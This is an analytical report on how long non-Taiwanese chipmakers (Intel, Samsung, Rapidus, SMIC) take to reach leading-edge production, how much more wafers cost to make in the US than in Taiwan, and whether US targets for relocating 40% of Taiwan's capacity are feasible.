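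Intel's output on its 18A process is still small. BlueFin estimated that Intel's fabs in Arizona and Oregon together made about 30,000 18A wafers a month, less than a fifth of TSMC's target for 3-nanometre wafers. This was enough for Intel's own products in July 2026. By late 2026, however, Intel could meet only half of the demand for its chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *Erste Tools in Intels Fab 62 in Arizona* (2026), though the shortage also affected older processes.

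Intel has taken much longer to finish its fabs than to develop its manufacturing process. It started work on two Arizona fabs in September 2021. One now makes 18A chips, but Intel didn't begin installing production machines in the other, Fab 62, until late 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*, Fab 62 should start mass production by late 2028, seven years after construction began.

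Intel's Ohio site is further behind. Intel announced it in January 2022 and promised production in 2025, then slowed the work to save money. It has only recently put up the first large beam of the first fab. Hardwareluxx considers production before late 2029 or 2030 unrealistic.

Intel has also struggled to find outside customers. Microsoft and Amazon said in 2024 that they would have Intel make chips on 18A. But by early 2026, none of the big companies that specialise in designing chips had publicly committed to the process. Microsoft's newer agreement with Intel covers server processors and packaging but does not clearly include wafers of Microsoft's own chips. TechSpot expects volume production for outside customers on the next process, 14A, in 2029. But Intel warned investors in July 2025 that it might stop developing 14A if it couldn't find a major customer.

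### Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas

Like TSMC in Arizona, Samsung set out to bring its own process to a new American site. In November 2021, it announced a $17 billion fab in Taylor and promised production in the second half of 2024. Tech Times' *Samsung Taylor Fab Production Confirmed for 2027* (2026) reports that the date slipped to 2025, then late 2026, then 2027. Samsung caused part of the last delay by switching from its planned 4-nanometre process to a 2-nanometre one.

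Samsung's US construction had its longest interruption through 2024 and into 2025 because the company had no committed customers and poor yields, according to press reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. American builders had little to do with the delay. As Samsung scaled back the project, the US government cut its maximum grant from $6.4 billion to $4.745 billion.

In July 2025, Tesla gave Samsung a reason to finish its Taylor plant by signing a $16.5 billion contract, running to 2033, for chips made there. Samsung began moving machines into the plant in April 2026. Margaret Han, a Samsung vice president, said the following month that customers would begin production in 2027.

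Reports from unnamed industry sources disagree about when trial runs will start at Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas. In September 2026, CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026), a Russian article citing DigiTimes, expected trial production within weeks. In November, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) gave the later date of December. One of Tesla's main chips for Taylor has also reportedly been delayed by about six months, which would push its volume production towards late 2027. If the fab reaches volume production only then, it will have taken six years from the announcement, compared with four and a half for TSMC's first Arizona fab.

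Outside estimates of Samsung's 2-nanometre yield range from 50% to 80%. Asianet Newsable's *Samsung's $37B Texas chip plant installs machines for Tesla production* gives an industry estimate of 50–60%, compared with 80–90% for TSMC, while CNews reports a recent rise to about 80%. The Samsung estimates must describe its Korean lines, since its plant in Taylor, Texas, had not yet made any chips. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, argues that yields in Texas will determine whether Samsung can turn a few large orders into a wider recovery.

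Samsung plans to make up to 50,000 wafers a month at Taylor. It also wants to start a second fab there and finish it by 2030.

### Rapidus and the jump to 2 nanometres

Rapidus is the best test of how long a new company would need to start making advanced chips, because it began with no fab and no manufacturing process. Japanese industry and government set it up in August 2022, when Japan's own companies were making logic chips no finer than about 40 nanometres. Rapidus planned to skip the generations in between and start volume production at 2 nanometres in 2027.

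IBM supplied Rapidus with its 2-nanometre technology, which it had shown in a test chip in 2021. *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that IBM researchers have transferred key parts of the process. About ten IBM engineers work at the Rapidus plant in Hokkaido. But IBM sold its own chip factories in 2015 and has never made 2-nanometre chips in volume. Unlike TSMC in Arizona, Rapidus therefore has no mother fab, an established factory running the same process, to compare its results with.

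Rapidus moved through the early stages quickly. It opened its pilot line in April 2025 and showed working transistors that July, three years after its founding. As of February 2026, it planned to start mass production at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan's government and private investors*. It needed about ¥4 trillion to do this and had commitments for ¥1.7 trillion. Later reports put government support alone at ¥2 trillion to ¥3 trillion, probably because some include money the state has promised but not yet paid.

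The next stage has been harder. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Rapidus had not yet made a working cell of SRAM, the fast memory inside every processor. They said it had needed one by the summer to stay on schedule, and they also described problems with dust in the cleanroom. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) and *2奈米技術傳卡關 Rapidus量產恐延後 日本降低對台依賴遇阻* (聯合新聞網) relay Bloomberg's report. Rapidus replied that it was still working towards its 2027 target but would not discuss technical details.

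A chipmaker that can make a few good transistors is still far from having a process that customers can use. A basic SRAM cell stores one bit in six tightly packed transistors, which have to match each other closely, and an advanced processor contains hundreds of millions of these cells. If one cell in a million failed, a chip with 300 million of them would have 300 faults, and spare cells could repair only some of these.

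On 3 December, two weeks after the Bloomberg report, Rapidus confirmed a delay but gave a different reason. It said some chips would not enter mass production until the year ending March 2029 or later, because customers working on AI now wanted more demanding specifications (CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*). Simpler chips are still due by March 2028, but Nikkei reports that Rapidus will make only small quantities of them and that the large orders are likely to be for the delayed AI chips (relayed by 聯合新聞網's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*).

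More demanding customers may well have contributed to the delay, but technical trouble probably did too. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Rapidus could still succeed, several years late, according to DonanımHaber's *Japonya'nın 2 nm çip hedefi tehlikede*. The company said in February that it was talking to more than 60 possible customers. By July, none had committed to buying in volume, according to James (2026) in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

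### China's attempt to do without foreign technology

China has made the fullest attempt at self-sufficiency. Its ten-year industrial plan of 2015 made chips a priority, and its national chip fund has raised about 687 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion) in three rounds since 2014. The US cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019 and restricted the whole Chinese chip industry in 2022, and no company has ever sold China an EUV machine.

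SMIC, China's largest foundry, has kept advancing with the older immersion machines. It began making 14-nanometre chips in late 2019. Huawei's processors returned to the phone market in August 2023 as 7-nanometre-class chips made by SMIC. In late 2025, SMIC made Huawei's Kirin 9030 on an improved process called N+3.

The research firm SemiAnalysis took apart a Kirin 9030, a chip that SMIC makes on its N+3 process. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the work. That is slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process that entered production in 2020, so SMIC was about five years behind TSMC in density. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that N+3 is 38% less dense than Intel's 18A.

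The Kirin compares worse on power. Its fastest core uses 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's small, low-power cores scores 20% higher on a standard test using one watt. SMIC also has to use multi-patterning for the finest lines. According to the summary, SMIC's next generation could in theory match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, but getting there would be much harder than the last step.

SMIC does not publish yields, and its sales are a poor guide to them. It used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and earned record revenue, but it is the only company mass-producing 7-nanometre-class logic in China, so Chinese designers of AI chips have no domestic alternative (Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026)). Customers with a choice might reject its prices or quality.

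Huawei is also trying to get round the lack of EUV by stacking layers of logic. It says its first stacked processor, the Kirin 9050, is in mass production and has 53.5% more transistors in the same area, according to *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Stacking fits more transistors into a package without shrinking them, so the figure is a poor measure of progress in SMIC's process.

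China's machine makers now sell large numbers of etching and deposition machines, but they are making about five of their most advanced lithography machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML (James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Shanghai Aishengna had delivered its first five immersion machines by July 2026, and chipmakers were still testing them for 28-nanometre production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). SMIC still relies on ASML machines for its best chips.

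The evidence on a Chinese EUV machine is thinner. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers working under false names built it with parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). The government wants it to make chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. These accounts rely on unnamed sources. By October 2026, the prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, which relays a Korea Herald report. The mirrors may be the hardest part, because China has struggled to match Zeiss's optics (Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*).

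A Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, has exhibited a separate EUV light source but did not switch it on. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts and expects to sell the technology in three to five years. Commercial machines need about 500 watts. ASML's early machines had sources of 10 watts in 2007 and 11 watts in 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Chipmakers began using EUV in volume in 2019. At that pace, China would need another 7 to 12 years, until 2033–2038, to reach volume use.

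Chinese engineers might move faster, since they know the method works and can study ASML's parts. But Langdao probably measured its 15 watts at the plasma, before the losses in the mirrors, so its source may be weaker than ASML's early ones. Experts interviewed by the Korea Herald doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. The 2028 and 2030 targets are for the first chips, and building enough machines for a leading-edge industry would take several more years.

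### How long Taiwan took

Taiwan also started with foreign technology. In 1976, a government research institute licensed an outdated chipmaking process from RCA, an American electronics company, and sent engineers to the US to learn it. In 1987, the government founded TSMC with private investors and the Dutch company Philips, which also provided technology. TSMC overtook Intel with its 7-nanometre process in 2018, 31 years after its founding and 42 years after the RCA licence.

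Those 31 years are a poor estimate of how long a newcomer would take today. TSMC had to catch up with companies that introduced a new generation every two or three years, and it did not pass them all until Intel ran into problems. A country that wanted a fab for today's N3 chips would have a fixed target, and it could buy today's machines unless export controls prevented it.

Some things were easier for Taiwan, though. Its engineers learned on simple processes and improved step by step, while Rapidus has to learn at 2 nanometres. Taiwan could also buy foreign machines throughout its rise. China has to develop its own EUV machine, so it could take even longer than Taiwan did.

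### Companies that gave up, and new ones

About two dozen companies made leading-edge logic chips in the early 2000s and only three do now, so looking only at those three makes catching up seem easier than it is. GlobalFoundries, which took over AMD's factories in 2009 with money from Abu Dhabi, later licensed a 14-nanometre process from Samsung and acquired IBM's chip business. It was developing a 7-nanometre process in New York state but stopped in August 2018 because it did not expect enough customers to justify the cost. UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, also stopped pursuing smaller nodes that year.

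The most prominent new entrant of 2026 is Musk's Terafab, which has not yet shown a working process of its own. In China, SMIC has licensed its two newest processes to Hua Hong, the country's second-largest foundry, according to 虎嗅网. Hua Hong could become a second source of 7-nanometre-class chips sooner than a company starting alone, because SMIC can show it a working line.

### How long each stage has taken

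The table shows years from the start of each attempt. SMIC's figure starts from its 14-nanometre production, so it covers only the step to 7 nanometres.

| Attempt | Start | First working devices | Volume production | Good yield | Outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 18A | July 2021 | August 2024 (3 years) | Second half of 2025 (4 years) | Expected in 2027 (6 years) | Volume planned for 2029, on 14A (8 years) |
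| Samsung, Taylor | November 2021 | Trial run due in December 2026 (5 years) | Planned for 2027 (5–6 years) | Unknown | Tesla, signed before production |
| Rapidus | August 2022 | Transistors in July 2025 (3 years) | Small volumes by March 2028, AI chips later (5–6 years or more) | Unknown | None committed in volume |
| SMIC, 7-nanometre class | Late 2019 | By 2022 (2–3 years) | 2023 (4 years) | Not published | Huawei, with no other source |

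Intel and Rapidus both had working devices after about three years, so company size seems to matter less at that stage than later. Intel then reached volume production in about another year, while Rapidus expects to need more than two years to make even small quantities. Unlike Rapidus, Intel could draw on experienced production staff and use its own processors as a first product.

Samsung and Intel have both fallen years behind schedule. Samsung expected to need about three years in Taylor, Texas, and now expects five to six. Intel expected to need three to four in Ohio and will probably need about eight. TSMC, by contrast, started volume production at its first Arizona fab in the year it originally promised. If any company other than TSMC promises a fab in three years, it could reasonably be expected to take five or six.

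A lack of money and customers caused much of the delay in Texas and Ohio, and a government determined to replace Taiwan's output could supply both. It would have more trouble speeding up the work on yield at Intel or on SRAM at Rapidus, because engineers have to find and fix faults through repeated trials.

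## How much more would chips cost to make outside Taiwan?

A leading-edge wafer probably costs 10–20% more to make in a new US fab than in an equally new fab in Taiwan, before subsidies. The gap can exceed 50% while the US fab is using only part of its capacity. It can reach 100% if the Taiwanese fab is several years old and its owner has written off most of the machines. Published estimates range from under 10% to more than 100%, mostly because they compare different pairs of fabs.

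### What goes into the cost of a wafer

The usual measure is levelised cost, the average cost of a wafer over the whole life of a fab:

levelised cost = present value of all costs ÷ present value of all wafers

"Present value" means a dollar spent or a wafer made ten years from now counts for less than one today, because investors expect a return while they wait. A chipmaker spends billions before it sells any wafers, so opening late raises the levelised cost even if the building costs no more.

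The McKinsey Global Institute estimated the shares for a Taiwanese fab that makes 400,000 wafers a year at 28 nanometres:

| Item | Share of levelised cost |
|---|---|
| Equipment | About 35% |
| Materials | 25% |
| Construction | 10–15% |
| Utilities | 10–15% |
| Labour and maintenance | The remaining 10–20% |

Building the same fab in the US costs at least twice as much as in Taiwan. Construction makes up 10–15% of the cost of a wafer, so doubling it raises that cost by 10–15%.

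Higher construction costs explain 30–40% of the cost gap between Asia and the West, according to the McKinsey Global Institute, which implies a total gap of about 25–50%. The lower end is more plausible. Labour makes up less than 10% of the cost in Taiwan but explains about half of the gap between the US and Taiwan, so a total gap of 50% would require American labour to cost at least three and a half times as much per wafer as in Taiwan. US power prices are 40% lower than Taiwan's, which partly offsets these costs.

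### Why machines matter more at the leading edge

Machines account for well over two-thirds of the cost of a wafer at TSMC's Arizona plant and labour for less than 2%, according to a TechInsights analysis reported in TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Operations Only 10% More Expensive Than Taiwanese Fab Operations* (2025). Because machines cost about the same everywhere, location should affect the cost of these chips less than that of 28-nanometre ones.

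The extra cost depends on which fabs are compared. As a rough example, *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical 5-nanometre fab that makes 35,000 wafers a month, needs about $20 billion of investment and costs about $1 billion a year to run. According to TrendForce, Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte said that the building accounts for $4–6 billion of a $20 billion fab and that construction costs about twice as much in the US as in Taiwan.

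The example assumes $15 billion of machines, written off over five years, and a building that costs $5 billion in Taiwan and $10 billion in the US, written off over 20 years. It also assumes that running costs are the same in both places and rise and fall with output. It leaves out interest.

| Fab | Yearly cost ($ billion) | Wafers a year | Cost per wafer | Compared with a new Taiwanese fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
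| New, in Taiwan | 4.25 | 420,000 | $10,100 | – |
| New, in the US | 4.50 | 420,000 | $10,700 | 6% more |
| New, in the US, 60% full | 4.10 | 252,000 | $16,300 | 61% more |
| Older, in Taiwan, two-thirds of machines written off | 2.25 | 420,000 | $5,400 | 47% less |

Building a new fab in the United States instead of Taiwan adds only 6% to the cost of each wafer. Running the fab at 60% of capacity adds far more, because the cost of the same machines is spread over fewer wafers. The older Taiwanese fab makes wafers at half the cost of the new American one, but an older American fab would also make them at about half the cost.

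A small fab, like an empty one, has machines that sit idle. If a step needs the capacity of 1.2 machines, the owner has to buy two and leave them idle 40% of the time. A fab ten times as large needs exactly 12 machines and can use them all fully.

The absolute costs in the example are now too low. BCG's 2023 update, *Navigating the Semiconductor Manufacturing Costs*, estimated that a 2-nanometre-class fab finished in 2026 would cost $35–43 billion over ten years, compared with about $30 billion for the 5-nanometre fab in the example. But the comparison between countries depends mainly on the proportions, which have probably changed less.

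### What the rival figures measure

The best-known estimate is that chips cost about 50% more to make in the US, a figure that commentators usually credit to Morris Chang, TSMC's founder. In 2022, he called the American effort to bring chipmaking home "a very expensive exercise in futility" (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025, *TSMC Overseas Fabs*).

In 1996, Morris Chang's TSMC and three of its customers set up WaferTech, a fab in Washington state. The fab took four years to run normally, and its profit margin on identical products stayed 20–25% below that of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan.

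That experience may explain much of his estimate. TSMC's profit was about 45% of revenue in 1995, so $100 worth of chips cost it about $55. If WaferTech's margin was 20–25 percentage points lower, the same chips cost $75–80 there, or 36–45% more. If its margin was instead a fifth to a quarter lower than TSMC's (34–36%), they cost only 16–20% more. Either way, the margin comparison comes from one fab with much older technology.

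Varas and colleagues found in 2020 that a new US fab cost 25–30% more over ten years than one in Taiwan or Singapore, counting the initial investment and running costs minus government incentives. Incentives accounted for 40–70% of the gap, so without them a US fab would have cost roughly 8–18% more. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which wanted subsidies, co-wrote the study, but the 8–18% figure is close to TechInsights' estimate of under 10%.

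TechInsights has published two very different figures for the extra cost of making a wafer in Arizona. In March 2025, its analyst Dan Hutcheson wrote that an Arizona wafer cost less than 10% more than a Taiwanese one. A reader objected that the company's cost model showed it costing more than twice as much. Hutcheson (2025) replied in *The Chip Insider* that he had compared two hypothetical fabs with the same capacity and equipment, built at the same time. The model compared Arizona with Fab 18 in Tainan, where TSMC had already written off much of the early cost.

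| Source | US cost compared with Taiwan | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Chang | About 50% more | Production in general |
| Varas and colleagues (2020) | 25–30% more | Ten-year cost of new fabs, after incentives |
| Exyte | About 100% more | Construction only |
| Hutcheson | Under 10% more | Wafers from two identical new fabs |
| TechInsights' cost model | Over 100% more | Wafers from a new fab and a partly written-off one |
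| McKinsey Global Institute | 25–50% more (implied) | Lifetime cost of 28-nanometre wafers |

Comparing a new fab in Taiwan with a new fab elsewhere is most useful for estimating the cost of rebuilding Taiwan's capacity, because extra capacity in Taiwan would need new fabs too. The comparison with an older fab matters more for a company trying to win customers from TSMC today. Hutcheson says one of the industry's oldest rules is that a new fab should never compete against one whose owner has already written off its costs.

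Estimates also differ on what it costs to run a fab in Arizona. Patel and colleagues write that some items there cost many times as much as in Taiwan. Most of TSMC's suppliers of raw materials had no plants in Arizona in 2025, and the fab bought its gases from an outside company's plant, whereas in Taiwan TSMC uses its own systems. A failure at that plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million. One accident is weak evidence about normal costs, but a comparison of two imaginary fabs can easily miss such costs. They are one reason to expect a gap of 10–20% rather than the 6% in the example.

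Comparisons of wafer costs also leave out yield. Most of Arizona's early chips were about one square centimetre, while TSMC made Nvidia's processors of nearly eight square centimetres in Tainan, according to Patel and colleagues. Since small chips have higher yields, Arizona's good early results don't prove that it could make large AI processors as cheaply as Taiwan.

### What TSMC's profit margins show

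TSMC doesn't publish the cost of a wafer at each site, but it estimates how much its foreign fabs reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. In late 2025, it expected a reduction of 1–2 percentage points for that year, according to Taiwan News. In July 2026, TSMC forecast that new foreign fabs would reduce the margin by 2–3 points in their early stages and 3–4 points later, as it builds more of them.

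These losses are small compared with TSMC's gross margin, which Observer reported as 66.4% for the third quarter of 2026. Starting 2-nanometre production in Taiwan lowers that margin by another 3–4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, about as much as all of TSMC's new foreign fabs will.

The loss for each foreign wafer is much larger. Suppose production costs are 33% of revenue but would be 30% if TSMC made everything in Taiwan. The extra cost of foreign wafers then depends on how many there are:

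| Share of output from the new foreign fabs | Extra cost per wafer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 33% |

More than 90% of TSMC's capacity was still in Taiwan in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, so the first row is the closest to the present. That row is still consistent with a gap of 10–20% between new fabs, because TSMC's average includes many older Taiwanese fabs, while its new foreign ones carry the full cost of their machines and some aren't yet running at full capacity. The average gap should narrow as the foreign fabs age, although TSMC will keep adding new ones.

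### Who pays the difference?

The US government pays part of the cost. TSMC's CHIPS Act award provides up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for three fabs costing more than $65 billion, according to NIST's page on the award. The grants cover about 10% of that investment, but only 2.5% of the $265 billion TSMC now plans to spend. They equal less than six weeks of TSMC's capital spending at its 2026 rate of $60–64 billion a year.

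Tax credits are worth more than the grants. The CHIPS Act originally offered a credit of up to 25% of eligible investment, according to BCG. If all of the $65 billion qualified, the credit would be worth $16 billion, and the grants and credit together would cover about 35% of the investment.

In the worked example, a 35% subsidy would cut the cost of a US wafer from $10,700 to $7,800, well below the cost of an unsubsidised wafer from a new Taiwanese fab. But Taiwan subsidises its fabs too. In 2020, Varas and colleagues estimated that its incentives covered 25–30% of a fab's ten-year cost. If the new Taiwanese fab received that much support, the subsidised US wafer would still cost 3–10% more than the Taiwanese one.

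Subsidies can have a similar effect in Europe. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that subsidies covering about half of the investment would cut the cost of a German 28-nanometre wafer from $4,000 to $3,000, close to the Taiwanese cost.

Customers pay another part of the extra cost. Mickle found that US-made chips cost them over 25% more, but that doesn't mean production costs rose by the same percentage. If production costs are a third of the price, a 50% rise in those costs requires a price rise of only about 17% to keep the chipmaker's profit per chip the same in dollars. TSMC can therefore make money in Arizona even if Chang was right about the cost.

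Makers of AI processors can easily afford the higher price. At TSMC's current margin, the $10,100 wafer in the example would sell for about $30,000. If the wafer holds 40 large working chips, a 25% price rise would add about $190 per chip. An AI processor uses one or two such chips and sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Companies that make cheap phones or appliances would find the increase much harder to absorb.

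Tariffs can undo some of the subsidy. Hutcheson calculated that the tariffs announced in April 2025 would raise the price of an imported high-NA EUV machine from $500 million to $604 million. A fab needs at least two, so the tariffs would add at least $208 million to its costs. He expected tariffs on machines, parts and materials to bring the US cost disadvantage close to 25%, unless the government exempted them.

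The worked example gives a similar result. A 21% tariff on every machine would raise the US fab's cost disadvantage from 6% to 21%. It would also cost about $3.2 billion per fab, more than the $2.2 billion per fab that TSMC's government grant provides for the three fabs it supports. Fabs can't avoid such tariffs completely by buying American machines, because many of these contain imported parts.

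### Does more money buy speed?

A chipmaker can shorten construction by spending more. It can pay for night shifts, start building the shell before it has customers, or bring in experienced contractors, as TSMC did in Arizona. It can also convert or extend an existing fab, which BCG estimates saves one to two years compared with a new site.

TSMC already has a strong reason to spend more to build fabs faster. At TSMC's current margin, the US fab in the example would earn about $700 million in gross profit per month at full production. The company also had $110 billion in cash and securities in mid-2026. If another $100 million could reliably open a fab a month sooner, TSMC would probably have spent it already, at least while demand for its chips exceeds supply.

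Public money would make more difference to a company short of customers or cash, as Samsung was in Texas and Intel in Ohio. The McKinsey Global Institute considers a clear subsidy for each wafer the most effective kind, because it brings in revenue sooner. CHIPS Act grants instead reimburse investment after a company reaches construction, production and commercial milestones, so the company has to finance the work first.

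Paying more can't quickly increase the number of EUV machines or experienced engineers. A chipmaker that outbids others for them mostly takes them from another chipmaker.

Money also can't replace the time engineers need to get a new process working. When an analyst asked about government support for Intel, Wei said that money was welcome but that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust mattered more, according to TSMC's July transcript. He said that a customer needs about five years to learn a foundry's technology, make test chips and prepare for production with the foundry. Wei has an interest in discouraging customers from switching, but Intel's slow progress with 18A yields, despite its government money, supports his view that money isn't enough.

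## How much of Taiwan's output could be matched abroad by the early 2030s?

In January 2026, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said he wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production to the United States. Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice premier, answered in February that this was "impossible".

Lutnick's main reason was security. "You can't have all semiconductor manufacturing 80 miles from China," he said, according to Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent*. He also threatened tariffs of 100%. Cyprus Mail reported that Taiwan would face them if the production didn't move, but DW understood him to mean that Taiwan had already avoided them by agreeing to a trade deal. In September 2025, he had proposed splitting production equally between the United States and Taiwan, and Taiwan had rejected that too.

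Cheng refused to move existing capacity to the US but did not object to expansion there, according to Focus Taiwan. Companies could expand abroad if they stayed rooted in Taiwan and kept investing there. She expected capacity in Taiwan, including planned fabs, to remain far larger than anything Taiwanese companies built abroad.

### What the two sides signed

The two governments' representatives signed a memorandum on 15 January 2026. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* summarises the main terms:

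- Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in US chip, energy and AI production.
- Taiwan will guarantee at least $250 billion of credit for further investment, including by suppliers.
- The US will cap its general "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%, down from 20%.
- A Taiwanese company building US chip capacity can import up to 2.5 times that capacity free of any future chip tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times once the project is complete.

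Lutnick said in September that the deal called for Taiwan to move 40% of its chip production, according to *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (Taipei Times, 2026). The Commerce Department's summary does not include that target.

The import quotas may explain the 40% figure. For every ten wafers a company can make at a finished US fab, it can import 15 wafers' worth of chips free of chip tariffs. If it sells both the imported and the US-made chips in the US, ten of every 25 wafers, or 40%, are made there. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests a much easier goal than moving 40% of Taiwan's industry.

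The deal's future is also uncertain. A fuller trade agreement followed in February, but Taiwan still had to submit it to its legislature, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. In September, *Lutnick*, a Taiwanese television report by Chen and Chi, said that questions remained over the agreement and Taiwan's tariff treatment.

### 40% of what?

Lutnick has used the 40% figure for at least four different things:

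| Date | What the US would have 40% of |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Taiwan's chip supply chain and production |
| February 2026 | The world market in leading-edge manufacturing |
| September 2026 | World semiconductor production |
| December 2026 | The cutting-edge chips that Americans use |

In September and December, he added that the share could later reach 50%, and both times he gave the starting point as less than 2%. That figure cannot be the US share of all chip production, although the Taipei Times reported it that way in September, because his own department put the US share of wafer fabrication at just under 10% in 2024. It is more believable for cutting-edge chips, which is how The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026) reported his December statement.

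The December target is by far the easiest to meet. If Americans use a quarter of the world's leading-edge chips, the US would need to make only 10% of world output to match 40% of what they use. Lutnick could therefore meet that target while missing the one he set in February.

### Moving capacity and adding capacity

Moving 40% of Taiwan's capacity would leave 60% on the island. If Taiwan keeps all of its fabs, the US has to build more to reach the same share, because each new fab also adds to the total. If T is Taiwan's capacity and s is the US share of the two countries' combined capacity, the US needs

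US capacity = T × s ÷ (1 − s)

For a 40% share, that is two-thirds of Taiwan's capacity. For 50%, it is as much as Taiwan has.

The number of wafers that fabs abroad would have to match depends on which chips are counted. Zeng reported a TSMC target of 165,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres, a process that TSMC ran only in Taiwan in 2026. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hunt, 2022), a CSET policy brief, puts Taiwan's 5-nanometre-class capacity in 2021 at the equivalent of 160,000 wafers a month. Across all nodes, TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.5 million a month, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). If 90% came from Taiwan, TSMC's fabs there made about 1.34 million a month.

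| Chips counted | Taiwan (wafers a month) | Moving 40% to the US | Building until the US has 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nanometres | 165,000 | 66,000 | 110,000 |
| 3- and 5-nanometre classes | 325,000 | 130,000 | 217,000 |
| All TSMC nodes | 1,340,000 | 540,000 | 890,000 |

These are rough figures. The second row combines data from different years and may count some machines twice, because TSMC is converting 5-nanometre lines to 3 nanometres. The third row leaves out Taiwan's other chipmakers.

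At 20,000 wafers a month per fab, producing 110,000 wafers a month would take five or six fabs, which is within TSMC's plans for Arizona. Reaching 40% of TSMC's total output would take about 45 fabs. Cheng was therefore right about the January version of the target, at least within a presidential term that ends in January 2029.

Growth in Taiwan's capacity would make any given share harder for other countries to reach. With 110,000 wafers of 3-nanometre capacity, the US would have a 40% share if Taiwan's capacity stayed the same, 31% if it grew by half, and 25% if it doubled.

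Taiwan is also adding capacity. Observer reported in October 2026 that TSMC had nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants in development, with 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. If they were all the same size, 28–32% of the new capacity would be abroad. With these plants alone, the foreign share of TSMC's total capacity would be lower, because over 90% of its existing capacity is in Taiwan.

### Does TSMC's 30% still hold?

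TSMC has said that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond will be in Arizona once it completes its announced fabs. Wei made the statement before the July 2026 expansion (*TSMC plans to make 30 percent of 2nm chips in Arizona*), but the City of Phoenix still gave the same figure when it announced the larger plan.

For Arizona's share to stay at 30%, Taiwan's capacity would also have to grow a lot. Under the earlier plan, four of the six Arizona fabs were for 2-nanometre or newer processes. If those four made up 30% of the total and all fabs were the same size, Taiwan would have had the equivalent of just over nine such fabs.

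Reports disagree on how many of the four plants added in July will make wafers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), two will, and the other two are for packaging. According to the city's announcement, all four will. If TSMC's plans for Taiwan stayed the same, Arizona's share would rise to 39% with two more wafer plants and 46% with four. To keep the share at 30%, TSMC would have to increase its planned 2-nanometre capacity in Taiwan by half if two of the plants made wafers, and double it if all four did.

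A 50% increase is possible, given how much TSMC is building at home. But the 30% appears in the background section of the city's announcement, so it may be an older figure. Until TSMC gives a new figure, 30% is a reasonable estimate for the earlier plan but may be too low for the larger one.

The 30% figure also has no date and excludes 3-nanometre chips, most of which TSMC will continue to make in Taiwan. Arizona's share of all TSMC's leading-edge chipmaking will therefore be below 30% for some years.

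### The forecast of 28% by 2032

Varadarajan and colleagues forecast in 2024 that the US would have 28% of the world's capacity for logic chips finer than 10 nanometres by 2032, up from zero in 2022. They expected Taiwan's share to fall from 69% to 47% and South Korea's from 31% to 9%. Europe and Japan would together have about 12%.

The rise from zero is less steep than it looks because Varadarajan and colleagues counted only processes newer than 10 nanometres. That left out capacity Intel already had in the US, on a process it called 10-nanometre. Hunt considered this process comparable to TSMC's 7-nanometre process, and put Intel's US capacity on it at the equivalent of 80,000 wafers a month in 2021.

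By 2032, the category "finer than 10 nanometres" will include some fairly old processes. Varadarajan and colleagues expected "leading edge" to mean finer than 3 nanometres by 2030. Their 28% figure is therefore not comparable with TSMC's 30%, which covers one company and only its newest nodes.

Since the forecast, companies have delayed or cancelled some projects and expanded others. Intel's Ohio fabs are years late, and the company has cancelled its fab in Magdeburg, Germany, which Varadarajan and colleagues listed among Europe's main projects. TSMC has expanded its plans for Arizona, where it was planning only three fabs when they wrote. Taiwan has also expanded faster than they expected. They counted seven new fabs planned there by all local companies, but TSMC alone now has 13 plants in development there, though some are for packaging.

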